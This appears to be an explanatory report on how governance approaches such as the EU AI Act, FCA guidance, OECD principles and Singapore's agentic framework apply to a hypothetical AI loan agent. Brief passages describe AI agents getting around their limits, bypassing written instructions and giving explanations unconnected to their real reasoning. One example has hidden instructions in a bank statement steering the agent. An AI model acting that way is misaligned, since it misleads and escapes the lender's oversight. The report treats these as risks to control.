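# Governance philosophies for human-AI relationships and what existing regulatory approaches can and cannot do

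## What changes when an AI system acts instead of advising

AI governance is the set of laws, technical standards and internal controls that governments and organisations use to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. People who work on it disagree about its main purpose. Some want mainly to prevent harm, while others focus on protecting individual rights, establishing when an AI system deserves reliance, or compensating people who are injured. Each of these views is a governance philosophy, and they lead to different laws. A legislator focused on prevention will require tests before a system goes on sale, while one focused on victims will decide who must compensate them.

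Much of this thinking took shape when AI systems produced a score, a forecast or a paragraph of text and left the next step to a person. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. That move changes the human-AI relationship. *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)* (Engin, 2025, revised March 2026) uses that term for how a deployment divides authority, autonomy and accountability between people and AI systems, and leaves aside the psychology of how people get on with them.

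### One lender, three stages

A hypothetical lender operates in the UK and the EU and uses an AI system for consumer loans. At first the system only answers questions. When a customer asks what early repayment would cost, it finds the clause and explains it, and nothing changes unless she acts on the answer.

Later the lender lets the system gather her payslips and bank statements, assess her credit and recommend a limit of £5,000. A loan officer reads the recommendation and approves, changes or rejects it.

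Then the lender stops sending ordinary cases to the officer. The system sets the limit and pays the money into the customer's account, and the officer sees an entry in a log the next morning. The lender has changed what the system is allowed to do, though the underlying model may be the same throughout.

At this point the system is plainly an AI agent, because it plans steps towards a goal, uses outside tools and acts without approval of each step. "Agent" is a technical term, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, does not define it. The paper instead identifies agents by five features: they break a goal into sub-tasks, call on tools such as databases or payment systems, carry out intermediate steps on their own, change something in the outside world, and adjust their plans in light of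 the results. By these criteria, the loan agent was already partly an agent when it collected payslips without anyone approving each request. Being an agent is a matter of degree, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, places most agents short of full autonomy.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study from Queen Mary University of London with funding from Microsoft, distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. Goal autonomy stays with the human user, while the agent has solution autonomy, the freedom to choose the means to a goal that a person has set. The lender's goal might be to lend to creditworthy applicants within one working day. The agent would then decide which documents to request, which databases to search and whether to bring in another AI system to check an employer's details.

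Decision authority, unlike autonomy, is the legitimate entitlement to decide, which a person may hold or hand to a system. A system can have one without the other. An automated scorecard that refuses everyone below a fixed score has authority over the outcome but no freedom in how it reaches it. When the loan agent only recommends limits, it has considerable freedom in how it builds the file, but it isn't entitled to decide. Once it sets limits and pays out, it has both freedom and authority. If an officer approves every recommendation without checking it, the agent's real autonomy is higher than the firm's policy states. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) makes this point about approval in general.

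Accountability concerns who must answer for an outcome, whoever or whatever produced it. *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?* (2022), a German study of automated decisions in organisations, uses Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a social relationship with five parts: an actor, a forum the actor must answer to, the relation between them, the content of the account, and the possible consequences for the actor. For a bad loan, the actor might be the lender, the forum the FCA, the relation a regulatory duty, the content the lender's records of the decision, and the consequence a fine. The loan agent fits badly as the actor because it has no money or licence to lose. There may still be more than one actor. *Computer Says No* (2021) adopts Maranke Wieringa's finding that several parties around an algorithmic system owe explanations, both inside the organisation and outside it.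 The lender can therefore give the agent authority and autonomy by changing a setting, but accountability stays with people and firms.

### How far firms let agents act

A survey of UK financial firms gives some idea of how common this is. The Bank of England ran it with the FCA, published it on 26 October, and used it as the basis for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions on agents. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of those 105 had deployed agents, and the same share used them to support human decisions. 46% had agents that carry out actions within preset rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents that start and complete actions with little real-time human involvement. No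 more than 9% expected to let agents trade, start payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting plans for the next year.

The loan agent that pays out by itself is therefore ahead of ordinary practice among these firms. The firms reported on themselves, and the two regulators present the results as evidence about the participants, not the whole sector. The figures also depend heavily on how autonomy is defined. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, which found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy. The Alliance and the British survey could both be right if the Alliance counts agents that act within preset rules as autonomous, since the British survey counts those agents separately.

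AI systems' technical ability is growing faster than their permission to act. Mills cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of the longest software tasks that leading models complete about half the time. The time a person would need for these tasks rose from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to twelve hours in February 2026. A success rate of about half is too low for lending, so the measure does not show that agents are ready for it. But Mills expects that many firms could move much further towards delegation by 2030.

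### The firms behind the agent

Three firms, including the lender, built the agent. A model company trained a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks and which other firms use to build systems. A software firm turned the model into a lending product and connected it to credit databases and payment systems. The lender bought the product, added its own lending rules and put it to work. These firms form an AI supply chain. The applicant at the end of the chain is an affected person, meaning someone affected by the system's decision, whether or not she uses the system.

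The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended it this July. The Act has its own names for these roles. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a provider develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or professional that uses an AI system under its own authority. The model company is therefore the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the loan agent, and the lender is the agent's deployer. If the lender had commissioned the agent and run it under its own name, it would be both provider and deployer. Nannini and colleagues stress that the model and the system built on it are legally separate and carry separate duties. Usage varies elsewhere. Reed and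 colleagues, for example, call the software firm the "deployer" and the lender the "user".

No single firm in this chain understands the whole system. The model company knows its model's general weaknesses and common failures, but not that a lender will use it to judge self-employed applicants. The software firm customises the model but is often smaller and less technically capable than the model company. The lender best understands its own plans but may not know about weaknesses that others found earlier. Reed and colleagues give several reasons why firms don't learn about risks from one another. Suppliers keep some information confidential and haven't noticed some of the risks themselves. Other risks arise only when separately built parts work together, so no single firm's tests would reveal them. The lender could demand information by contract, but it would have to know what to request.

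The problem appears on a small scale in system prompts, which are standing instructions that a firm adds to a model to shape every later answer. *Position is Power* (2025) explains that each organisation in the chain can add its own instructions but can see only those. Suppose the software firm has told the loan agent to keep conversations short, and the lender has told it to ask about all sources of income. If the agent starts to skip questions about freelance work, the lender's staff will not find the cause in their own instructions.

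Control, like knowledge, is divided among the firms. The lender can switch the agent off or cut its permissions, but it cannot retrain the model. The model company can, but it is not involved in the lender's daily business. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) concludes that distributed responsibility strains forms of accountability that assume more centralised control, and adds that researchers have documented fairly little about the actual links between firms.

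The British survey suggests that this ignorance is common. DIGIT reports that third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms classed as highly material. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relaying the *Financial Times*, adds that only 24% of firms said they understood such third-party systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on their suppliers' assurances. This lack of understanding matters even more where several laws require answers about the same system.

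### The working parts of a regulatory approach

A regulatory approach, whatever its philosophy, needs a fact that triggers it, a duty or right that follows, and someone to enforce it. It can take effect before a system's release, during its operation, or after a decision or a harm.

When the loan agent comes under a rule depends on what triggers that rule. Much of the AI Act depends on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Nannini and colleagues list creditworthiness assessment among the uses that make a system high-risk, the class for which the Act requires its fullest safeguards. On that reading, the loan agent becomes high-risk when it begins to recommend limits, before it moves any money. British financial regulation applies to activities, so FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses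 technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that technology companies could come under financial regulation as their systems become able to arrange borrowing or make payments for consumers. For a supplier outside the financial sector, the move from advice to action may therefore be what triggers regulation.

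Rules also differ in what happens once they are triggered. A duty may require a result, such as fair treatment of customers, or a procedure, such as testing the system and keeping logs. A right lets the affected person demand something, such as an explanation or a new decision. A public authority may enforce the rule, or a court may do so when someone brings a claim. A voluntary code may have no enforcer outside the firm that adopted it.

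### The assumption of knowledge and control

Reed and colleagues examined four bodies of rules: UK regulation of online platforms, data protection law, UK financial regulation and the AI Act. They found that all four assume a responsible human can foresee the risks of an activity and control the technology that carries it out. If something still goes wrong, the firm should be able to explain why. They add a condition from the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, that the same party must have both knowledge and control at the same time. UK financial regulation makes the shared assumption explicit through the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes named staff personally responsible.

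The assumption is plausible while the loan agent only recommends, because the officer sees each proposal before money moves and can refuse it. Once the agent acts, solution autonomy weakens every part of the assumption.

The first problem is that the lender can't easily foresee what the agent will do, because it has specified a goal but not how to reach it. Suppose the agent finds that applicants who send their payslips late default slightly more often, and begins to give them lower limits. Many of these applicants are late because their employers issue payslips late. Nobody at the lender chose this policy or would have thought to forbid it. Reed and colleagues warn of this kind of error because an agent imitates causal reasoning and may mistake a correlation for a cause.

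Control weakens because the agent may not keep behaving as it did in testing. It may use other AI systems that the lender has never vetted. Its behaviour may also change gradually through memory, feedback or new tools, without any new release. Limits on its actions help, but training that rewards an agent for reaching its goal may also reward it for getting around them. Explanation weakens too, because the agent can give a fluent account of why it set a limit at £2,000, but that account need not reflect what produced the number.

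One objection is that firms have always answered for employees, whose actions managers cannot fully foresee either. Reed and colleagues reply that agents are less predictable than staff, because their decisions do not follow human mental processes and because an agent from an outside supplier may have a quite different tolerance for risk from the firm that uses it. This is a difference of degree. Loan officers also mistake correlations for causes, but managers have long practice in guessing how people go wrong. Treating the agent as a machine does not remove the difficulty, because a firm's legal responsibility for a failed machine also depends on which failures the firm could foresee and what precautions it took.

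The paper explicitly limits its argument to the claim that responsibility based on human foresight and control may become increasingly unworkable. It does not argue that regulators must excuse firms. Mills is more confident in the existing British framework, which he calls sound overall, and reports that no firm he heard from argued for changing the senior managers' model of accountability. He too expects accountability to become harder to trace as agents do more. The two accounts differ mainly over how well existing duties can handle this difficulty.

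### The approaches compared

Engin distinguishes governance philosophies that start from principles, risk, rights and trust. Rules for model developers, sector regulation, human oversight and liability cut across these four. Roughly in order of when they act, the approaches line up as follows:

| Approach | Main aim | Parent discipline | Trigger | Moment of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles | Guide conduct by shared values | Moral philosophy and professional ethics | An organisation's decision to adopt them | Mostly before release |
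| Risk categories | Prevent harm | Product safety law | The system's intended use | Mostly before release, with later monitoring |
| Rules for model developers | Contain dangers that spread from widely used models | Safety engineering and product regulation | The model's generality and capability | Before release and while the model is on offer |
| Sector regulation | Protect customers and keep the sector stable | Administrative law and economics | A regulated activity, such as lending | Permission beforehand, supervision during operation |
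| Human oversight | Keep a person able to understand, correct or stop the system | Human factors research | Use of a system in decisions with serious effects | During operation |
| Trust and graded autonomy | Match reliance to what the system deserves | Psychology of trust in automation | A change in the system's authority or autonomy | Continuously during operation |
| Individual rights | Protect dignity, equality and privacy | Human rights and data protection law | A decision about a person, or use of that person's data | Mostly after a decision |
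| Liability | Compensate victims and deter carelessness | Private law, including tort, contract and agency | Loss or injury | After harm |

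## Ethical principles and voluntary frameworks

In governance by principles, a body such as an international organisation or a professional association agrees on a list of values, turns them into guidance, and relies on organisations to adopt it. A lender, for example, is free to ignore the guidance. If it adopts the guidance, its staff must decide what a word like "fairness" means for someone who wants to borrow £5,000, and then build that meaning into the permissions, tests and instructions of its AI loan agent.

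The method comes largely from medicine. In the 1970s the American philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed four principles for doctors and researchers: respect patients' autonomy, avoid harm, do good and act justly. Their approach, known as principlism, leaves people to work out what the principles require in each case and to balance them when they conflict. It followed scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which American researchers left Black men untreated for decades. Older professional codes had stressed the doctor's duty to do good and paid little attention to what patients wanted.

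AI ethics borrowed its method and much of its content from medical ethics. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) reports that at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and that many had converged on something close to the four principles of medical ethics.

### The OECD and IEEE principles today

The first set that governments agreed between them is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, lists five principles:

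- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, with fairness and privacy among them
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and the principles themselves in May 2024. The current text calls for ways to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. Firms should be able to trace the data, processes and decisions behind an output, and people harmed by an output should get enough information to challenge it. For a lender, this means at least an off switch, a usable log and an explanation for applicants it rejects. How much of each is enough depends on the context and the state of the art, and both qualifications recur throughout the text.

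OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but governments that adhere to one make a political commitment to do their best to follow it. *Evolving with innovation*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 47 jurisdictions that adhere to the AI recommendation, including the EU. In February 2026 the OECD added voluntary guidance for companies on checking for harm. Its six steps are to write responsible conduct into company policies, look for actual and possible harms, stop or reduce them, track the results, report on them, and help to put harm right. The last step could matter to a rejected applicant, because other frameworks offer less on remedies.

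*Ethically Aligned Design*, published by IEEE, the world's largest technical professional organisation, sets out eight principles for people who design systems, including human well-being, transparency, awareness of misuse and operator competence. IEEE has since produced more specific tools, including the 7000 series of technical standards, on subjects such as privacy and algorithmic bias, and a certification programme called CertifAIEd. A lender, for example, can require a certificate from the firm that supplies its software.

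### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Mittelstadt accepts that principles have shaped medical practice. He argues that they had four supports that AI development lacks, so similar principles for AI give little reason to expect similar results.

Doctors share a basic aim, the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent party whose interests they must put first. With the loan agent, the software firm wants sales, the lender wants loans that customers repay, and the applicant wants credit she can afford. Hospitals face financial pressure too, as Mittelstadt concedes, but strict regulation limits how far they can put money ahead of patients.

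Medicine also has a long professional history, including a record of its failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for example, followed Nazi experiments on prisoners. Over time the profession developed a detailed account of what a good doctor does. AI developers come from many disciplines, often never see the people their systems affect, and have no comparable account. Their principles therefore use words that people with different political views understand differently. One manager at the lender might call the agent fair if it approves the same share of applicants from each ethnic group, while another might want it to treat applicants with the same risk of default alike. If default rates differ between the groups, the agent usually can't satisfy both managers.

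Even people who agree on a principle need a way to apply it. Medicine has ethics committees, precedents and licensing bodies for hard cases, while methods for building values into software have mostly stayed in universities. Mittelstadt describes translating principles into norms and then into technical requirements, with a new value judgement at each stage. The lender might start from fairness, adopt the norm that the agent shouldn't penalise people for things outside their control, and conclude that late payslips must not affect a credit limit. Someone could accept the principle and still reject the requirement, because late paperwork may help to predict default.

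The fourth support is accountability. A negligent doctor can be sued or lose her licence, but a software engineer expelled from IEEE can usually keep working. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that codes had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. This is the firmest evidence in his argument, though it concerns professional codes in general and predates most AI principles.

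Seven years later, this last contrast has weakened. The AI Act places legal duties on providers, and a British lender can lose its permission to lend. Mittelstadt wrote that principles would be a success if they led to regulation with clear fiduciary duties. The AI Act doesn't go that far, because it doesn't require the software firm to put the applicant's interests ahead of its own.

### What principles contribute

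According to *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024), many AI ethicists now accept that a focus on principles was at best insufficient. Defenders now claim less for principles. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) responds to Munn's criticism that principles are meaningless, isolated and toothless. It grants that they are neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, but defends them as one part of a working procedure. That procedure is an assurance argument, a structured case for why a particular system is ethically acceptable, which includes a place to set out trade-offs openly.

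Principles also give people a shared vocabulary. If the lender's engineers, lawyers and loan officers all have "explainability" on their list, someone is likely to raise it before they finish the design. Raising such concerns can become a professional norm, and staff who hold that norm are less likely to treat later regulation as a formality. Changing norms helped move medicine from "doctor knows best" towards informed consent, although scandals and legislation also contributed.

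The vocabulary of voluntary frameworks sometimes passes into binding law. In November 2023 the OECD redefined an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. In 2024 the EU put almost the same words into Article 3 of the AI Act. The scope of a law that covers the loan agent therefore follows the wording of a non-binding text. The EU took only the definition from the OECD, and its own legislators wrote the duties and fines attached to it.

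Law can also come before ethical principles. The US Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, four years before the Belmont Report set out principles for research on human subjects.

### Singapore's framework for agents

On 22 January 2026 Singapore launched a voluntary framework written specifically for agents. Raji and Bashir knew of no other formal framework of this kind when they wrote *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, revised the framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies, and the current version is 1.5 (*Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, IMDA, 2026). It holds that transparency, accountability and fairness still apply to agents but need translating into practice. Its advice is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, so it fits the lender well.

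IMDA first wants an organisation to judge whether an agent suits the task. The possible harm is greater when the agent can access sensitive data, change records or take actions that are hard to undo. Errors become more likely as the agent gets more freedom, a more complex task or more contact with outside systems. Once the loan agent pays out money, it has nearly all of these risk factors.

The lender should then limit the agent's powers. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy in choosing how to act. It recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs, along with its own digital identity so that the organisation can trace its actions to whoever is responsible. Nobody should be able to give an agent wider permissions than they hold themselves. If a loan officer may approve up to £5,000, an agent acting for her should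 not be able to pay out £6,000. The payment system should block the larger sum, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a written instruction.

The IMDA case study closest to the loan agent comes from Bank of Singapore, a private bank in the OCBC group. Its agents read tax filings, company reports and property documents and draft a memo on the source of a customer's wealth. They make no credit decisions, and staff check and approve the memo. The bank has stopped at the equivalent of the loan agent's second stage, where the agent prepares the file and a person decides.

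IMDA holds that organisations and their staff remain accountable for what their agents do. The lender's leadership would set the permitted uses, its product team would test and monitor the agent, its security staff would try to break it, and its loan officers would report errors. A contract should settle what the software firm must secure and disclose. If the firm won't disclose enough, the lender should consider giving the agent less to do.

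IMDA also recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible steps, such as payments, which seems to rule out the loan agent's third stage. But it also describes having a person approve only payments above a set amount, and it accepts that continuous oversight becomes impractical at scale. The lender could set that amount at £500 or £5,000 and say it follows the framework either way.

The technical advice is more concrete. Before release, testers should run the whole workflow many times and check whether the agent follows policy, calls the right tools with the right inputs and asks for approval when it should. The lender would then introduce the agent gradually, keep logs, set alerts and review any change to the model or its tools. A trial by Google and Singaporean agencies shows the value of checking each step. An agent that filled in social assistance applications included irrelevant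 personal details in a significant number of cases. Its recorded reasoning sometimes treated these details as relevant or assumed that all available information had to be passed on. A loan agent could similarly pass on irrelevant details from a customer's bank statements.

Some firms enforce limits in hardware. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, uses an agent to run its payroll. Each month, the human resources director first issues a digital credential that specifies which records the agent may use and the most it may pay, and secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. The lender could issue a similar credential for each loan. This would stop the agent from paying out too much, but not from giving lower limits to people whose payslips arrive late, because the lender allows it to set limits. To catch that, the lender would have to monitor outcomes, and someone would have to decide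 that the pattern is wrong.

IMDA also gives responsibilities to users, who include both customers and staff. Customers should know that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do, how it uses their data and whom to contact if they are unhappy with a decision. Staff need training in how agents commonly fail, and enough practice to keep their own skills. A loan officer who only reads a log each morning may lose the ability to assess a file herself. IMDA suggests that organisations could ask users to double-check all the information an agent provides, but this works badly for lending because an applicant has no means of checking a credit assessment.

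*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), from Singapore's government technology agency and a university partner, offers organisations a more detailed framework. Users list what an agent can do (such as carry out business transactions), work out how each ability could fail and what harm would follow, and then choose technical controls. For the loan agent, one risk might be that an applicant hides instructions in a bank statement to raise her own limit. A suitable control would be a separate check on the limit before payment. This is the kind of translation that Mittelstadt found missing, although Khoo and colleagues expect significant risk to remain even after several controls.

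### Whether firms keep their commitments

IMDA's case studies depend heavily on the firms' own accounts, so they show what firms can do but not how many do it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, an independent study by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), uses public records to score 16 companies on eight commitments that the US government had secured from 2023 onwards. The average score was little more than half of the available points, and the highest, OpenAI's, was 83%. On protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Because the study could count only what companies had made public, a low score may reflect secrecy. Secrecy has some justification in matters of security, but it leaves outsiders with commitments that they can't check and so can't rely on.

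Disclosure about agents is also patchy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, covered 30 prominent agents. The developers of 25 had disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23. Developers may have tested more than they disclosed, and not disclosing results does not necessarily break a commitment. But a lender that follows IMDA's advice to demand transparency from suppliers will often have very little published information to start from. Academic research on governing agents does not yet fill the gap. Raji and Bashir examined 21 peer-reviewed papers and classed only one as empirical.

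Firms have a stronger reason to follow a voluntary code when it helps them meet a legal duty, as the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models does.

### Where principles run out

A list of values doesn't show which should take priority when they conflict. Suppose the loan agent could predict default better by reading every line of a bank statement, including payments to a clinic or a church. Better predictions would spare some customers loans they can't repay, but every customer would lose some privacy. The OECD describes its principles as complementary and wants people to consider them as a whole, which doesn't help the lender choose between better predictions and privacy.

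*Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) draws on principlism, particularly six conditions that Beauchamp and Childress set for any trade-off. Two of them are that no morally better alternative is available and that the infringement is as small as possible. These would rule out a lender reading all of an applicant's data if income and rent payments alone predicted default equally well. They wouldn't determine how much privacy to give up for a one-point fall in defaults.

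Voluntary principles also can't bind a firm that doesn't want them. If the model company ignores IMDA's guidance, the lender can switch to a better supplier where one exists, but the applicant has no such choice. A rival lender that skips the tests can launch its own agent sooner and more cheaply, so the firms that most need restraint may have the least reason to volunteer for it.

Principles are also hard to apply to an agent's individual steps. If the loan agent finds halfway through an application that a payslip is missing, it could ask the customer for it, estimate her income from bank statements or pass the case to an officer. Each choice is arguably fair, so the principle of fairness isn't enough to decide between them. *Agentic AI Demands a New Governance Playbook*, from the American industry self-regulation body BBB National Programs, argues that mainstream principles assume a degree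 of control that is at odds with agents' autonomy. It proposes, among other remedies, training agents to reason ethically when they make decisions.

IMDA puts more weight on fixed limits outside the model. These are easier to verify, but they work only for steps the lender has foreseen. Ethical training might cover the missing payslip as well, but the lender would then depend on the model developer's idea of fairness and would struggle to tell whether the agent had applied it.

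## Risk-based regulation and its categories

Voluntary principles let each firm decide how much care an AI system needs, whereas risk-based regulation has legislators make much of that decision in advance. They sort uses of AI by the harm each could do, ban the most harmful and require more precautions for the rest as the risk rises. A system's class therefore determines much of what its developer must do. The software firm behind the loan agent would have to test, document and monitor it for as long as it is in use if it fell into one class, but do little more than make sure customers know they are dealing with AI if it fell into another.

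### Risk as probability and severity

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. If the loan agent makes a £200 mistake in one application out of 100, the expected loss is £2 per application. If it leaks customer data in one application out of 100,000, at a cost of £200,000, the expected loss is also £2. The results are the same even though the lender can budget for the frequent mistakes, while the leak is rare enough that testing might never reveal it.

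In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the legal scholar Margot Kaminski links the modern idea of risk to the growth of insurance. In 1958, the US Congress added the Delaney Clause to food law, taking a zero-tolerance approach to additives that research had linked to cancer. But between the 1960s and the 1980s, US agencies turned to measuring risks and accepting some of them in return for benefits. Engineers similarly estimated how often each valve or pump in a nuclear reactor would fail and combined the figures into a probability of an accident.

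The AI Act takes its regulatory mechanisms from EU product safety law. For goods such as toys and lifts, legislators set broad safety requirements, and standards bodies fill in the technical detail. A manufacturer that follows the standards can presume that its product complies with the law.

As Kaminski explains, supporters of this approach doubt that lawsuits alone can deal with AI. If the loan agent wrongly refuses an applicant, she may never learn of the error, and if she does, she will struggle to prove what caused it. Her loss may be too small to justify a lawyer, even if thousands of others have suffered the same loss. A rule that applies before release protects all of them without anyone having to prove causation first. But the provider has to work out in advance what could go wrong, and Reed and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this reliably for an agent.

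### Kaminski's four models

Kaminski finds at least four kinds of risk regulation in laws that look alike. One kind, quantitative risk assessment, measures harms and weighs them against benefits. An official assessing the loan agent might compare the harm from wrong refusals and bad loans with the benefit of faster decisions. A very different kind uses risk assessment for democratic oversight. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act, an agency must publish an environmental impact statement before a project begins, so that the public can debate it.

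In another model, regulators spend their time where the risk is greatest. The Hampton Report, a 2005 British government review, recommended this approach for inspections. In the last of the four, enterprise risk management, a company runs a continuous internal process to find and reduce its risks. The US standards agency NIST publishes voluntary guidance of this kind for AI.

These models can conflict. If the lender had to publish its risk assessment, the public could challenge it, but staff might search less hard for faults that would embarrass the firm. Kaminski traces the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act to product regulation and the British model. Because she analysed the draft, her article can't show how the final Act works, though the final Act kept the draft's basic design.

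### The policy baggage of risk regulation

When legislators borrow risk regulation from other fields, they also take on its known weaknesses, which Kaminski calls its "policy baggage". For lending, the most serious weakness is that risk regulation works best on harms people can measure. A lender can count defaults and wrong refusals, but it can't easily measure the indignity of a refusal that nobody can explain, or the loss of privacy when software reads a year of someone's bank statements. These harms may therefore get less attention.

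Measurement can also hide a political choice. The lender's two managers who disagree about what makes the loan agent fair usually can't both get their way, and a technical standard that specifies one fairness metric decides between them while making the decision look technical. Kaminski draws here on Wendy Wagner, who called presenting policy decisions as scientific ones the "science charade". Both the draft Act and the final Act give much of the work of setting such standards to private standards bodies.

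Risk assessments usually measure effects across whole populations, so they can miss harm to a minority. If 95% of loan applicants get faster, more accurate decisions and freelancers get worse ones, the overall result may still look like an improvement. Risk-based regulators also tend to assume that firms will use the technology and should fix its faults. They will ask how to make automated lending fairer, but may never ask whether a machine should make lending decisions at all.

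Kaminski also criticised AI laws and proposals for making little use of licensing and liability. Under a licensing regime, the software firm would need a regulator's permission before selling the loan agent. A conditional licence might allow the agent to recommend limits but not to pay out, and the regulator could withdraw the licence if the firm broke that condition. Liability would compensate applicants and help regulators learn about harms they had missed. Kaminski found that much of the work the laws and proposals required would stay inside the companies that did it. She also criticised the lack of mandatory kill switches and fixed thresholds for shutting a system down.

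The final Act addresses some of Kaminski's criticism. It requires high-risk systems to be designed so that a person can stop them, and it gives some affected people a right to an explanation. It does not include a general licensing requirement for AI systems or a compensation scheme. Her criticism is strongest as a case for adding rights and liability to risk regulation, which she does not want to abandon.

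### The AI Act's classes

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including harmful manipulation, social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ninth ban, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026.

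Even an ordinary lender has to consider the bans. The ban on social scoring covers systems that rate people by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, where the rating leads to unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate or occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. Suppose the loan agent, left to choose its own methods, searches applicants' social media and lowers the credit limits of people with certain friends. The lender might then be close to a banned use, even though it never asked for this.

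The next level is high risk, which a system can reach in two ways. It may be a regulated product that needs an outside safety check, or a safety component of such a product. Or its intended use may appear in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, employment, policing and essential services. Credit scoring is on the list, but its entry excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

The list exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only carry out a narrow procedural task or prepare material for someone else's assessment. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, meaning they automatically evaluate things like a person's economic situation, health or behaviour.

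The tier below high risk covers systems with transparency duties. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and must mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect. Most other systems, such as spam filters, need no specific safeguards. Providers and deployers at every level must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. General-purpose models have separate rules, which depend on what a model can do.

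### What a high-risk provider has to do

Articles 9 to 15 set out the requirements for a high-risk system. Most of the work falls on the provider, which for the loan agent is the software firm.

Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs throughout the system's life. The firm must identify and estimate known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and take measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. It has to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Before release, it must test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance. For the loan agent, one threshold might be a limit on the share of creditworthy applicants it refuses, which the firm would have to choose and defend because the Act doesn't specify one.

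Article 10 requires the data sets that the firm uses for training and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. If nearly all past borrowers in the data had salaried jobs, the firm needs to fix that gap before the agent judges freelancers. The firm must also look for bias. The amended Act allows it to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, for this purpose under strict conditions, including that no other data would do.

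Article 11 requires technical documentation that shows how the system complies. Article 12 requires automatic logs that help people recognise risky situations and important changes to the system. Under Article 13, the firm must give deployers instructions that describe the system's abilities, limits and known risks. Article 14 covers human oversight. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Systems that keep learning must also have protection against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become later inputs. The loan agent could create such a loop if it refused freelancers, therefore collected no evidence that they repay, and then treated them as increasingly doubtful.

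Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a system meets these requirements. For credit systems, the software firm carries it out itself. It checks its quality management system, documentation and design process against the requirements, then signs a declaration, applies the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. Remote biometric identification may need an independent assessor, depending on the standards its provider has applied. Kaminski describes assessments of this type as a diluted form of central licensing. That description is fair for the loan agent, because the firm does much of the work a licence applicant would do but doesn't need an outside body's approval.

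After release, the software firm has to monitor the agent's performance and report serious incidents. The lender, as deployer, has to follow the instructions, monitor the agent and keep its logs. Some deployers must also assess effects on fundamental rights. Breaches of the main high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower ceilings for smaller firms.

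### The new timetable

None of these high-risk duties applies to the loan agent yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Annex III list. For high-risk systems linked to regulated products, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. The transparency duties for chatbots still apply from August 2026.

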